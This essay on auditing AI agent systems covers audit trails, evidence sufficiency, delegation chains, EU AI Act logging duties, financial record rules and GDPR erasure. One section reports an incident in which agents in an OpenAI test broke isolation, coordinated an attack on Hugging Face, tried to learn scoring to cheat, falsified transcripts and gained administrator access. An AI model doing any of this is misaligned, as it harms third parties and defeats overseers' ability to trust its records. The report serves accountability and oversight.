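*RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a tool for auditing automated reviews of contracts, applies a similar limit. It counts a replay under changed rules as supported only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative decision depends on, which excludes any change that would require a new answer from the model.

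*Insuring Every Action* (2026) collects each agent's proposed actions once, then tests them under many sets of rules and budgets. This fairly compares how the rules treat a fixed list of requests. But an agent whose second request failed might never have made the third, so the totals don't predict how agents would behave under each set of rules.

To estimate how the firms would respond to the new limit, a researcher would have to restore the market as it was after round 21, give the firms the new notice and let the models continue. Because the models' answers vary, the researcher would need many continuations under each limit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a similar method to find the causes of agents' failures. It restores the state at one step, changes something and runs the agent from there. Before relying on the results, it measures how often an unchanged replay produces the same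 action.

### Can outsiders replay the market experiment?

Outsiders don't currently seem able to replay the market system's decisions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that the full manifests and logs are in the study's "results artifacts", but they give no link, and the paper's public listing doesn't link to any code or data. There appears to be no public copy of the manifests, logs or interpreter, and no published replay by anyone else.

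The published excerpts allow only small checks. A reader can work out from Firm 2's notice that the penalties before the latest one totaled $1,586.20, but not how many there were or whether any was correct. If the researchers released the manifest, log, market history and interpreter for that run, along with any random draws, anyone could recompute its fines without access to GPT-5 Mini.

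## What can an auditor conclude, and who is answerable?

An auditor with the right files could confirm that the Controller followed the manifest when it fined Firm 2, but would need other evidence to find out who approved the manifest's rules and who is answerable for them.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to check its conduct and assign responsibility. They write an audit's verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), and each part depends on a different condition. The last column of the table applies the conditions to Firm 1's $560 fine from the earlier example.

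| Part | Condition | Auditor's question | Firm 1's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Action recoverability | What happened? | The firm lost $560 of its round 9 profit |
| *c* | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It was already under a warning from round 5 |
| *ν* | Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | The amount matches the manifest's 35% rate |
| *r* | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The Controller acted, but the log doesn't name whoever set the rate |
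| *σ* | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Only if an outside party holds a checkpoint |

To reconstruct an action, an auditor needs a log that records it in enough detail. Suppose a log contains all 100 of an agent's database calls, but each entry has only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct a call. The log has 100% coverage but only 20% fidelity. The auditor also needs to know what led to the action. If a rule blocked an agent's first email and a person approved a modified version, an auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent complied with the rule or found a way around it.

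Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about policy checkability. If an auditor needs a field to decide whether an action complied with a rule, and that field is missing from every entry that bears on the rule, the answer is "undecidable". The proof is simple, since the available fields can't include all the ones the auditor needs.

In the market system, for example, the Controller may suspend a firm only after a suspicious pattern has lasted for enough consecutive rounds. If the log doesn't record how long the pattern lasted, an auditor can't tell from it whether any of the 12 suspensions was justified, however many entries it has. The auditor could work out the length from the market history, but that is a separate record.

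The proposition covers rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It doesn't cover rules that take judgment to apply, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues also leave each operator to decide how much coverage and fidelity is enough, and they haven't yet used all five conditions in a complete audit of a working system.

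### From a statement to an auditable claim

Operators usually make broader statements than any record can settle. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard under which practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting an engagement. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition. Fixing the four elements in advance also prevents an operator from choosing the month or the interpretation of the policy that best suits the records.

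In Zhao's email example, the company states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the company in March 2026, under version 3 of policy P-7. Each email must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by the company's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

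This claim is narrower than the company's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows approval in batches. Evidence for the claim therefore doesn't fully support the statement.

The auditor can reach the same three verdicts as in Zhao's proof. The claim is "supported" if the records captured every relevant email and all of those emails complied, and "contradicted" if the records establish even one violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete. If the records establish neither verdict, the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

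### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao traces the March claim through five states, using records invented for teaching. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each write their own log. The last column gives the verdict an auditor would reach on the whole claim with only the evidence in that row.

| State | Evidence | Finding on the email | March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
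| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | None | Undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on email tx-19, which a person approved four seconds before delivery | Complied | Undecidable |
| C | The agent logged a confirmation for tx-23, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | Violated P-7 | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's log has no grant for tx-31, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | Undecidable |
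| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth | Undecidable |

The configuration in State A shows only what the agent could do. It lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. In State B, one email complied, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to support the claim.

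In State C, somebody using the account of a user called Alvarez clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The agent's own software recorded the click, but P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server, so the email broke the policy. Alvarez may still have wanted to send it. The records can't show what Alvarez understood, and the verdict doesn't determine who is legally responsible.

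In State D, somebody may have approved a grant whose record was lost with the server's log, so the auditor should not report a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. The violation in State C would also be uncertain if the lost hour had come before tx-23, because a batch grant from that hour might have covered the email.

State E is the mismatch discussed earlier, and as the completeness proof showed, a valid signed log can't support the March claim by itself.

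The same method turns the question about Firm 2 into a claim an auditor can check: in rounds 12 to 25, the Controller applied or refused every measure that the manifest required. If the auditor reran the Oracle as described earlier and found even one case with no matching entry, that would contradict the claim. Zhao hasn't tested whether auditors reach better verdicts with the method.

### How much evidence is enough?

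A less careful auditor might check only that a log exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measured how misleading that check can be, using 64 synthetic cases covering eight kinds of record, such as delegation tokens and logs of blocked tool calls. The evidence was complete in eight cases and had a deliberate defect in the other 56.

Three simple checks tested, respectively, for a trace (a record of the agent's steps), a ledger (such as a signed or hash-chained entry) and a file in a valid format. The table shows how often each check wrongly accepted the evidence as sufficient, out of eight cases per row.

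| Defect | Trace exists | Ledger exists | Format is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of who delegated or approved the action | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| No record of the policy applied | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Conflicting identities | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| No model version or other context | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Missing links between records | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the final action remains | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only documents written afterwards remain | 0 | 0 | 8 |
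| Share of all 64 cases | 75% | 50% | 75% |

All three checks failed whenever the evidence lacked the policy or the source of the agent's authority, which are among the first things an auditor needs. Solozobov built the test with equal numbers of each defect, so the percentages don't estimate how often real logs are inadequate.

The test also doesn't show that a more elaborate method gives better overall verdicts. Solozobov's scoring program, which examines eight properties of each decision, wrongly accepted no cases, but neither did two stricter checks, one that required a full set of documents and another that ran a validator designed for that kind of record. The program judged individual properties correctly only 56% of the time. Its advantage is that it tries to identify what is missing, as an auditor must do for an "undecidable" verdict. The underlying method, described in *Decision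 Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), covers only systems that act for a single principal, not agents working for several parties.

### Responsibility across several agents

When agents delegate work, the agent that carries out an action may not be the one that started it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on, or "skill", to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. A log that contains only agent B's call shows who acted last but not who asked for the work or how the skill was chosen.

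To preserve the chain, each entry has to refer to the one that caused it (field names and values invented):

```json
{"id": "e1", "actor": "user:okafor", "action": "request_report", "caused_by": null}
{"id": "e2", "actor": "agent_a", "action": "delegate", "caused_by": "e1"}
{"id": "e3", "actor": "agent_b", "action": "select_skill", "caused_by": "e2"}
{"id": "e4", "actor": "skill:lookup-2.1", "action": "call_service", "caused_by": "e3"}
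```

An auditor can start at e4 and work back to the user. If e2 is missing, the trail ends at agent B with a reference to the missing entry. Nian and colleagues count an action as fully attributed only if the whole chain survives, so this action would not qualify, even though half of the chain is intact. Their gateway, Aegis, records the agent that made the call and its session but not the full chain of delegation.

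Some outcomes can't be traced through a single chain. Neither firm in the market experiment could have divided the market alone, so a complete account of a case against Firm 2 would also include Firm 1's output. Nian and colleagues suggest recording such cases as a network of influences.

If the identifiers are lost, an auditor may still be able to infer from the text which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a tracing method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that only someone with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, that share fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

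That is too weak to support a finding against a particular agent. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that range, which suggests the measure is stricter than the share of correct guesses, but Nian and colleagues don't define it. Even perfect tracing would identify which agent wrote a passage but not who authorised the work.

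### Approvals, waivers and attestations

Even a complete chain of agents doesn't show who put them into service. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging three kinds of human decision alongside technical events. An approval authorises something, such as releasing a model to more customers. A waiver permits an exception to a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation records that someone vouches for a claim, such as that testing is complete. Each entry names the person or role responsible for the decision and gives its scope, conditions, reasons and any supporting documents.

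Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for audit trails with a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was running, what instructions it had, who approved its release and whether anyone authorised an emergency change. In many organisations this information is spread across emails, configuration files and other systems. With everything in one log, the bank could put the events in order, but Ojewale and colleagues stress that this would not establish their cause. The bank would still have to interview staff and examine other records to learn why the customer got bad advice.

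Waivers are especially useful for explaining why penalties are missing. Suppose an operator suspends fines for five rounds because of an error in the market data. Without a waiver in the log, an auditor who reruns the Oracle would find cases with no penalties and might conclude that the Controller had failed or that somebody had deleted entries.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in which staff record these decisions by answering prompts. Signatures are optional in the proposed format, so an unsigned entry might only show that someone typed a manager's name. As with Alvarez's confirmation, an auditor needs evidence from outside the program that the person made the decision.

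When agents work for different companies, each company may refuse to share its log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few fields that aren't sensitive. An auditor could then check how the records connect without seeing all of them.

### What investigators could establish about 1,200 agents

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what can be achieved with extensive but imperfect records. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

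By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the researchers established that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that those with impossible tasks could cheat. The researchers could also trace some chains of delegation. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent.

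METR is open about several gaps in this evidence:

- **Completeness:** After tracing a sample of 100 messages, the researchers estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere.
- **Integrity:** Agents had deliberately falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the researchers found were obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI also copied the message board after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.
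- **Analysis:** The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

In Zhao's terms, the evidence contradicts the claim that the agents were isolated, since one reliable exception is enough to contradict it. The claim that no agent altered the records afterwards remains undecidable because the researchers didn't have every relevant record, although they saw no successful attempt to edit the original transcripts.

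The investigation also couldn't settle who at OpenAI should answer for the incident. In early July, OpenAI paused some evaluations to deal with a security vulnerability, then approved restarting them on July 7. The main message board appeared the next day. An approval entry of the kind Ojewale and colleagues describe would identify who approved the restart and why. But Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problems.

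OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. OpenAI published its own findings the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

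### Records need someone who can act on them

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an operator can keep a perfect log and still be accountable to no one. Ojewale and colleagues similarly treat records as support for people who can question and sanction the actor, not as a substitute for them.

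METR could question OpenAI's staff, but only at the company's invitation, and it had no power to impose a penalty. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, with legislation to require it if companies don't agree. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

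But a forum can't do its job without records either. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. METR's main findings support this, since the researchers could hardly have counted the agents or explained their motives without the messages and transcripts.

But a forum doesn't always need the operator's log. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses a tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. To decide a case like that, a tribunal has to know what the chatbot told the customer, and the customer may have a copy. It may not need to know how the model produced the answer. Detailed logs are more important when the harm is hard to see from outside, or when several agents or companies contributed to it.

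The market system imposes consequences but includes only part of the relationship Bovens described. The Controller can fine a firm, but the firm cannot explain itself first. The people who wrote the rules face no questions or consequences within the system, because the governance graph contains only the firms' standings.

### Who answers for the rules?

A fine can follow the manifest exactly and still be unfair. In the earlier example, Firm 1 spread its output evenly over both products but couldn't pass the recovery gate because its rival kept specialising. Replaying the decision would give the same result, since the fault is in the rule. The Controller applied the rule correctly, so responsibility should lie with whoever approved the rule. An auditor would look for that person's reasons and for evidence that anyone had tested the rule on a case like this.

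Aldridge and Krawciw recommend this kind of review for trading agents, arguing that a firm should examine an agent's objective as rigorously as any other risk policy. The thresholds and fines in a manifest deserve similar treatment because they also determine which behaviour is profitable. Such reviews may be uncommon, since only 24 of the 75 large US money managers whose regulatory filings disclosed AI use reported a formal governance policy.

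A faulty Oracle is harder to detect. If a programming error makes it count one firm's output twice, rerunning the same version will reproduce the error and appear to confirm the fine. The auditor has to calculate the figures independently and compare them with the intended rule. This may be impossible for the thresholds in the market system, because the published manifest doesn't seem to include them. Without them, an auditor can't tell an error from a deliberately strict setting.

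The operator should answer to the firms for a faulty Oracle, because the operator chose the program and fined them based on its output. The operator may have a claim against the developer, especially if the developer attested that the program was tested. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a more difficult case, in which a supplier updates a model that a hedge fund relies on, and the fund's results change although no single component is broken. A log would need to record which version of the supplier's model was in use at the time of each decision, and the contract would have to specify in advance who must announce and test an update.

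Changes to the manifest need their own record. A new digest reveals that the file changed but not who changed it or whether they had the authority. An approval entry could supply this (field names and values invented):

```json
{"event": "approval", "subject": "manifest_change",
 "old_manifest": "a41f...", "new_manifest": "c07b...",
 "owner": "head_of_enforcement", "effective_round": 26,
 "reason": "recovery gate penalised firms for a rival's output",
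 "evidence": "replay-report-14", "signature": "92de..."}
```

The effective round prevents the operator from using the new rules to justify an old fine. The signature ties the change to a person, and the replay report lets a reviewer check the reason. If the same person wrote the rule, approved it and investigates complaints about it, the firms would have nobody independent to appeal to, even if all of these fields were accurate.

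## What records does the law require, and who may see them?

The main legal duty to keep logs of AI systems is in the European Union's AI Act, and it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include a bank's agent that assesses whether a customer can repay a loan and a public agency's agent that judges who is eligible for benefits. The agents in the market experiment probably wouldn't be covered, because the Act doesn't list deciding how much to produce as a high-risk use. The Act therefore applies mostly to decisions that institutions make using agents, and much less to decisions about agents, such as Firm 2's fine.

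### Three logging duties in the AI Act

The Act separates the ability to log from the duty to keep the logs. It divides that duty between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None for keeping the logs |
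| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

Under Article 12, the logs must record events relevant to identifying when the system may become dangerous or change substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

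If a pensions office runs a supplier's agent on its own servers, the office holds the logs and Article 26(6) applies to it. If the supplier hosts the agent, the supplier may control the logs, in which case Article 19 applies. The office and the supplier should agree in their contract who controls the logs before anyone needs them.

An auditor who opened a case a year after a decision could find that the operator had lawfully deleted the log, because the minimum retention period is only six months. But both articles also require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so an agency would struggle to justify deleting its logs while people could still appeal against its decisions. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

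None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts these delays at 16 and 12 months respectively.

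Logs also matter for reporting deadlines in other laws. Brömme points out that providers of high-risk systems will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. Under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, essential and important organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An operator with a reliable timeline can show when it learned of the problem, which is when the time limit usually starts.

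### What the Act leaves out

The AI Act doesn't require a manifest, a machine-readable file that fixes the rules and consequences before a run. It also doesn't require each log entry to link to the rule behind it. Providers must write technical documentation and manage risks, so some of a manifest's contents may appear in their files.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require a blockchain or cryptographic tamper evidence, such as a hash chain. The Act's cybersecurity article does require resilience against attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's use or outputs, but the operator is usually the party best placed to rewrite a log.

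The Act also doesn't require an independent record. A deployer can meet Article 26(6) with logs that only its own software wrote, and Zhao proves that an auditor can never certify compliance from such logs alone. Zhao also observes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A benefits office might log every error and software update but have no field for the official who approved a rejection. The log could help the provider find faults without showing a claimant whether a person had reviewed the case.

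### Standards that may fill the gaps

Standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements. None of the documents below is binding in itself.

| Document | Subject | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft European standard, voluntary even when final |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | International standards project, voluntary |
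| draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00 | Identity and authorisation of AI agents | Internet-Draft, creates no legal duty |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft, voluntary |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI | Initial public draft, voluntary |

The European draft could have the greatest legal effect. Once the European Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A provider may still use another method, but it then has to show that the method works.

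The third document is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It goes further than the AI Act on integrity by requiring tamper-evident audit records, but only as a condition of conforming to the draft. Zhao finds that its seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but omit the details that determine the action's effect. A conforming log could therefore show that an agent sent an email without showing who received it. The draft also leaves each organisation to set its own policy and the criteria for complying with it.

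The AI 300-1 draft from NIST, the US standards institute, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems "to future work". Documentation written to that draft could describe the model behind a pensions agent in detail but omit the approval step that is supposed to stop the agent from sending a letter.

### Finance regulated records first

US securities regulators faced the problem of editable records long before AI agents. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and dealers to preserve some records for three years and others for six. From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023, they may instead use a system with a complete audit trail.

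Suppose these rules covered the log with Firm 1's $560 fine. Under the first option, nobody could change the entry to $56 until the retention period ended. Under the second, an employee could change it, but the system would have to record the time of the change and, where applicable, who made it, and keep enough information to recreate the original. The second option suits records that sometimes need legitimate corrections. Neither option requires a hash chain or a checkpoint with an outside party, so a regulator still depends on the firm's storage system working as described. The firm must also designate a senior officer or an outside party who undertakes to give regulators the records if the firm doesn't. This gives regulators another way to get the firm's own record, but it doesn't create a second record.

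EU rules on algorithmic trading come closer to combining a manifest, a log and an independent record. A firm that trades at high frequency must keep a time-ordered record of all its orders, including cancellations, for five years, and give it to the regulator on request. For each material change to its trading software, a firm must be able to determine when the change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. An auditor would want nearly the same fields for a change to a manifest. Trading venues must also keep data on the orders they receive for at least five years, so a regulator can check each record against the other. A pensions office has no matching outside record of its decisions unless it arranges for one to be kept.

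The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, addressed AI agents in a consultation report in June 2026. The FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions but did not intend them as an international standard or a prescriptive approach. Under the third practice, institutions would use "enhanced documentation and logging" for agents where appropriate. For generative AI, the FSB gives prompt versions, model settings and logs of a model's reasoning as examples, but it doesn't ask for tamper evidence there. When a supplier controls these records, the FSB says the institution should secure timely information by contract.

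The same report describes banks that list each agent's tools and limits, and a few that "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries. Such an inventory resembles part of a manifest because it lists what an agent may do, but a program does not necessarily enforce it, and log entries need not refer to it.

The draft is more specific about financial transactions. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, it describes audit trails of every agent transaction and approval by two people for those above a threshold value. Thomas W, who responded to the consultation, thought the draft dealt well with producing evidence inside an institution but should cover more fully whether outsiders can rely on it. This criticism is fair, since a bank's supervisor is an outsider and may need to reconstruct a payment from the bank's own files.

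The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", saying that agents don't reason like humans. A bank could write an approval trigger into a manifest, and a log that included refusals would show whether the trigger worked.

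In the United States, six AI companies have agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls, where a logging requirement would most naturally appear, are due by 31 January 2027.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

A log that nobody can edit can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation may keep personal data only for as long as it needs it, and people can often require it to erase their data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims.

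If Article 26(6) is in force and a pensioner asks for erasure three months after an agent's decision, the office can refuse to delete any data it must keep in the log. If the pensioner asks ten years later, with no appeal pending and no other duty to keep the data, the office will probably have no grounds to refuse. But removing the entry would break a hash chain, and an auditor couldn't tell a lawful deletion from an attempt to hide something.

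Designers avoid this by keeping the content out of the chain. An entry could look like this (values invented):

```json
{"event": "c-2291", "sequence": 48210,
 "time": "2028-03-02T10:14Z", "tool": "send_decision_letter",
 "content_digest": "6be1...", "previous_entry": "d90f..."}
```

The pensioner's name, the complaint and the letter are in a separate encrypted file. The chain covers only the file's digest, so it can still be verified after the file is deleted. Kodathala uses this approach in aiAuthZ, where erasure clears the encrypted content but leaves the log's rows in place. Brömme recommends the same separation for trade secrets and raw transcripts, so that only digests leave the operator's storage.

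### Deletion by destroying a key

Deleting the file may not be enough, because copies survive in backups. If every copy is encrypted, the operator can instead destroy the key, which makes them all unreadable at once. How well this works depends on where the key came from.

Bindschaedler and colleagues derive their keys in two steps from one master secret:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

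event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from a secret. The same inputs always give the same key, and nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the key.

The arrangement suits selective disclosure. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three event keys, decrypts those files and checks each against the digest in the log. The three keys don't help open any other file. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can derive the key to every event in that batch.

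The same property makes erasure difficult. Destroying one event key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key material. But by their formula, anyone with the master secret can recompute the batch key too. To erase one pensioner's file permanently, the operator would apparently have to use new keys to re-encrypt every file it wanted to keep, then destroy the master secret.

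A separate random key for each person would be simpler. At 32 bytes each, the keys for a million pensioners would take up 32 MB, and the office could destroy one without affecting the rest. The office would still have to find every copy of that key, including any in backups or with auditors, and it couldn't recall a file an auditor had already decrypted.

Erasure also makes auditing harder. The log still shows that the agent sent a decision letter at 10:14, but nobody can check whether the decision followed the rules, so a claim that covers the letter may become undecidable. The office should therefore add an entry recording the erasure, its date and its legal ground, so that a later auditor can distinguish it from concealment.

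### Is the remaining digest personal data?

Someone may be able to link a digest to a person by guessing the file's contents, even though the digest looks like random characters. Suppose an encrypted file contained only a nine-digit pension number and the word "rejected". There are a billion possible numbers, and a modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 digests a second. Anyone who had the digest and knew the file's format could find the matching number in about a second by trying them all.

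Destroying the encryption key doesn't prevent this if the digest is computed from the unencrypted content, as it is in the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues. The content also has to include something unguessable, such as a random 128-bit number called a salt. The guesser would then have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for each pension number. The operator would store the salt inside the encrypted file, so destroying the key would make the salt unreadable too.

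Under European law, data are personal if they relate to someone who is identifiable by means that a person is reasonably likely to use. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on who can link the codes back to the names. A digest might therefore be personal data for the pensions office, which has a list of its cases, but not for a university that holds only a checkpoint.

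The entry's other fields, such as the time and the label "send_decision_letter", may be enough to identify the pensioner if the mailroom's register lists only one letter at 10:14. A salt doesn't prevent this, so the office might also have to make the time less precise or cut the link to the register.

Kodathala presents regulatory deletion and an unbroken chain as compatible. The chain does stay unbroken, but that alone doesn't make the deletion legally sufficient. Bindschaedler and colleagues more carefully describe the method as an operational mechanism, and say its legal sufficiency depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone can link the remaining fields to a person. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep digests of single entries off public blockchains, where the operator can't remove them. A Merkle root for a whole batch is safer, because someone guessing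 an entry's contents would also need the digests of the other entries.

### Public, regulator-only or confidential?

Article 21 of the AI Act requires a provider to give a competent authority access to its logs on a reasoned request, and the authority must protect trade secrets. The public has no right to read the logs. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a deployer's decision can in many cases ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not for the log itself. The GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their own personal data.

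A company can't refuse such a request simply by claiming trade secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the requester's. A bank could make the same claim about a lending agent's rules, but the court or authority would decide whether to uphold it.

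The case for publication is strongest for the manifest, because it need not contain personal data and outside readers could find unfair rules before they hurt anyone. A competent reader of the market manifest might have noticed that the recovery gate can penalise a firm for its rival's output. The main objection is that firms can game published thresholds. An operator could publish the rules and penalties and show the exact detection settings only to a regulator, but this would make the operator's decisions harder for the public to check.

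Publishing the log is riskier, especially in a market with few firms. Members of a cartel need to know whether the others are keeping to the arrangement, and they can learn this from a current list of standings. If the log shows that Firm 2 is still "fined" for specialising, Firm 1 knows that its rival hasn't returned to the shared market. If Firm 2's standing changes to "active", Firm 1 may suspect that the arrangement is over and retaliate. This hardly matters in the experiment, because both firms see each other's quantities, but where output is private, the regulator would be giving the cartel information it lacked.

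Something similar may have happened in Denmark. In 1993 its competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Economists who studied the case rejected a business upturn and capacity shortages as explanations, and argued that publication had weakened competition between the firms. Delaying publication by several months, or publishing totals instead of naming firms, would reduce the risk and still let the public see how often the system imposes penalties.

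Regulator-only access avoids most of these problems but depends on a regulator with enough staff and the will to inspect the records. A firm accused of a breach also needs to see the entries about itself, or it can't contest them. Full confidentiality is easiest to defend for records that would expose security weaknesses or that concern only an operator's internal work, but it prevents outsiders from checking the operator's account. Under selective disclosure, an operator that chooses which entries to disclose can pick the flattering ones, so the auditor should select entries from the complete list and then request the keys to them.

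Different parts of the record can have different readers:

| Record | Public | Regulator or auditor | Person or firm concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detection thresholds | Only if gaming is a small risk | Yes | Enough to contest a decision |
| Individual decisions | Delayed totals | Yes | Their own |
| Personal data and trade secrets | No | When a case requires it | Their own data |
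| Checkpoints | Yes, for whole batches | Yes | Yes |

Public checkpoints are useful even when the log is confidential, because a newspaper or a rival firm can keep copies of the checkpoints in case the regulator has grown too close to the companies it supervises.
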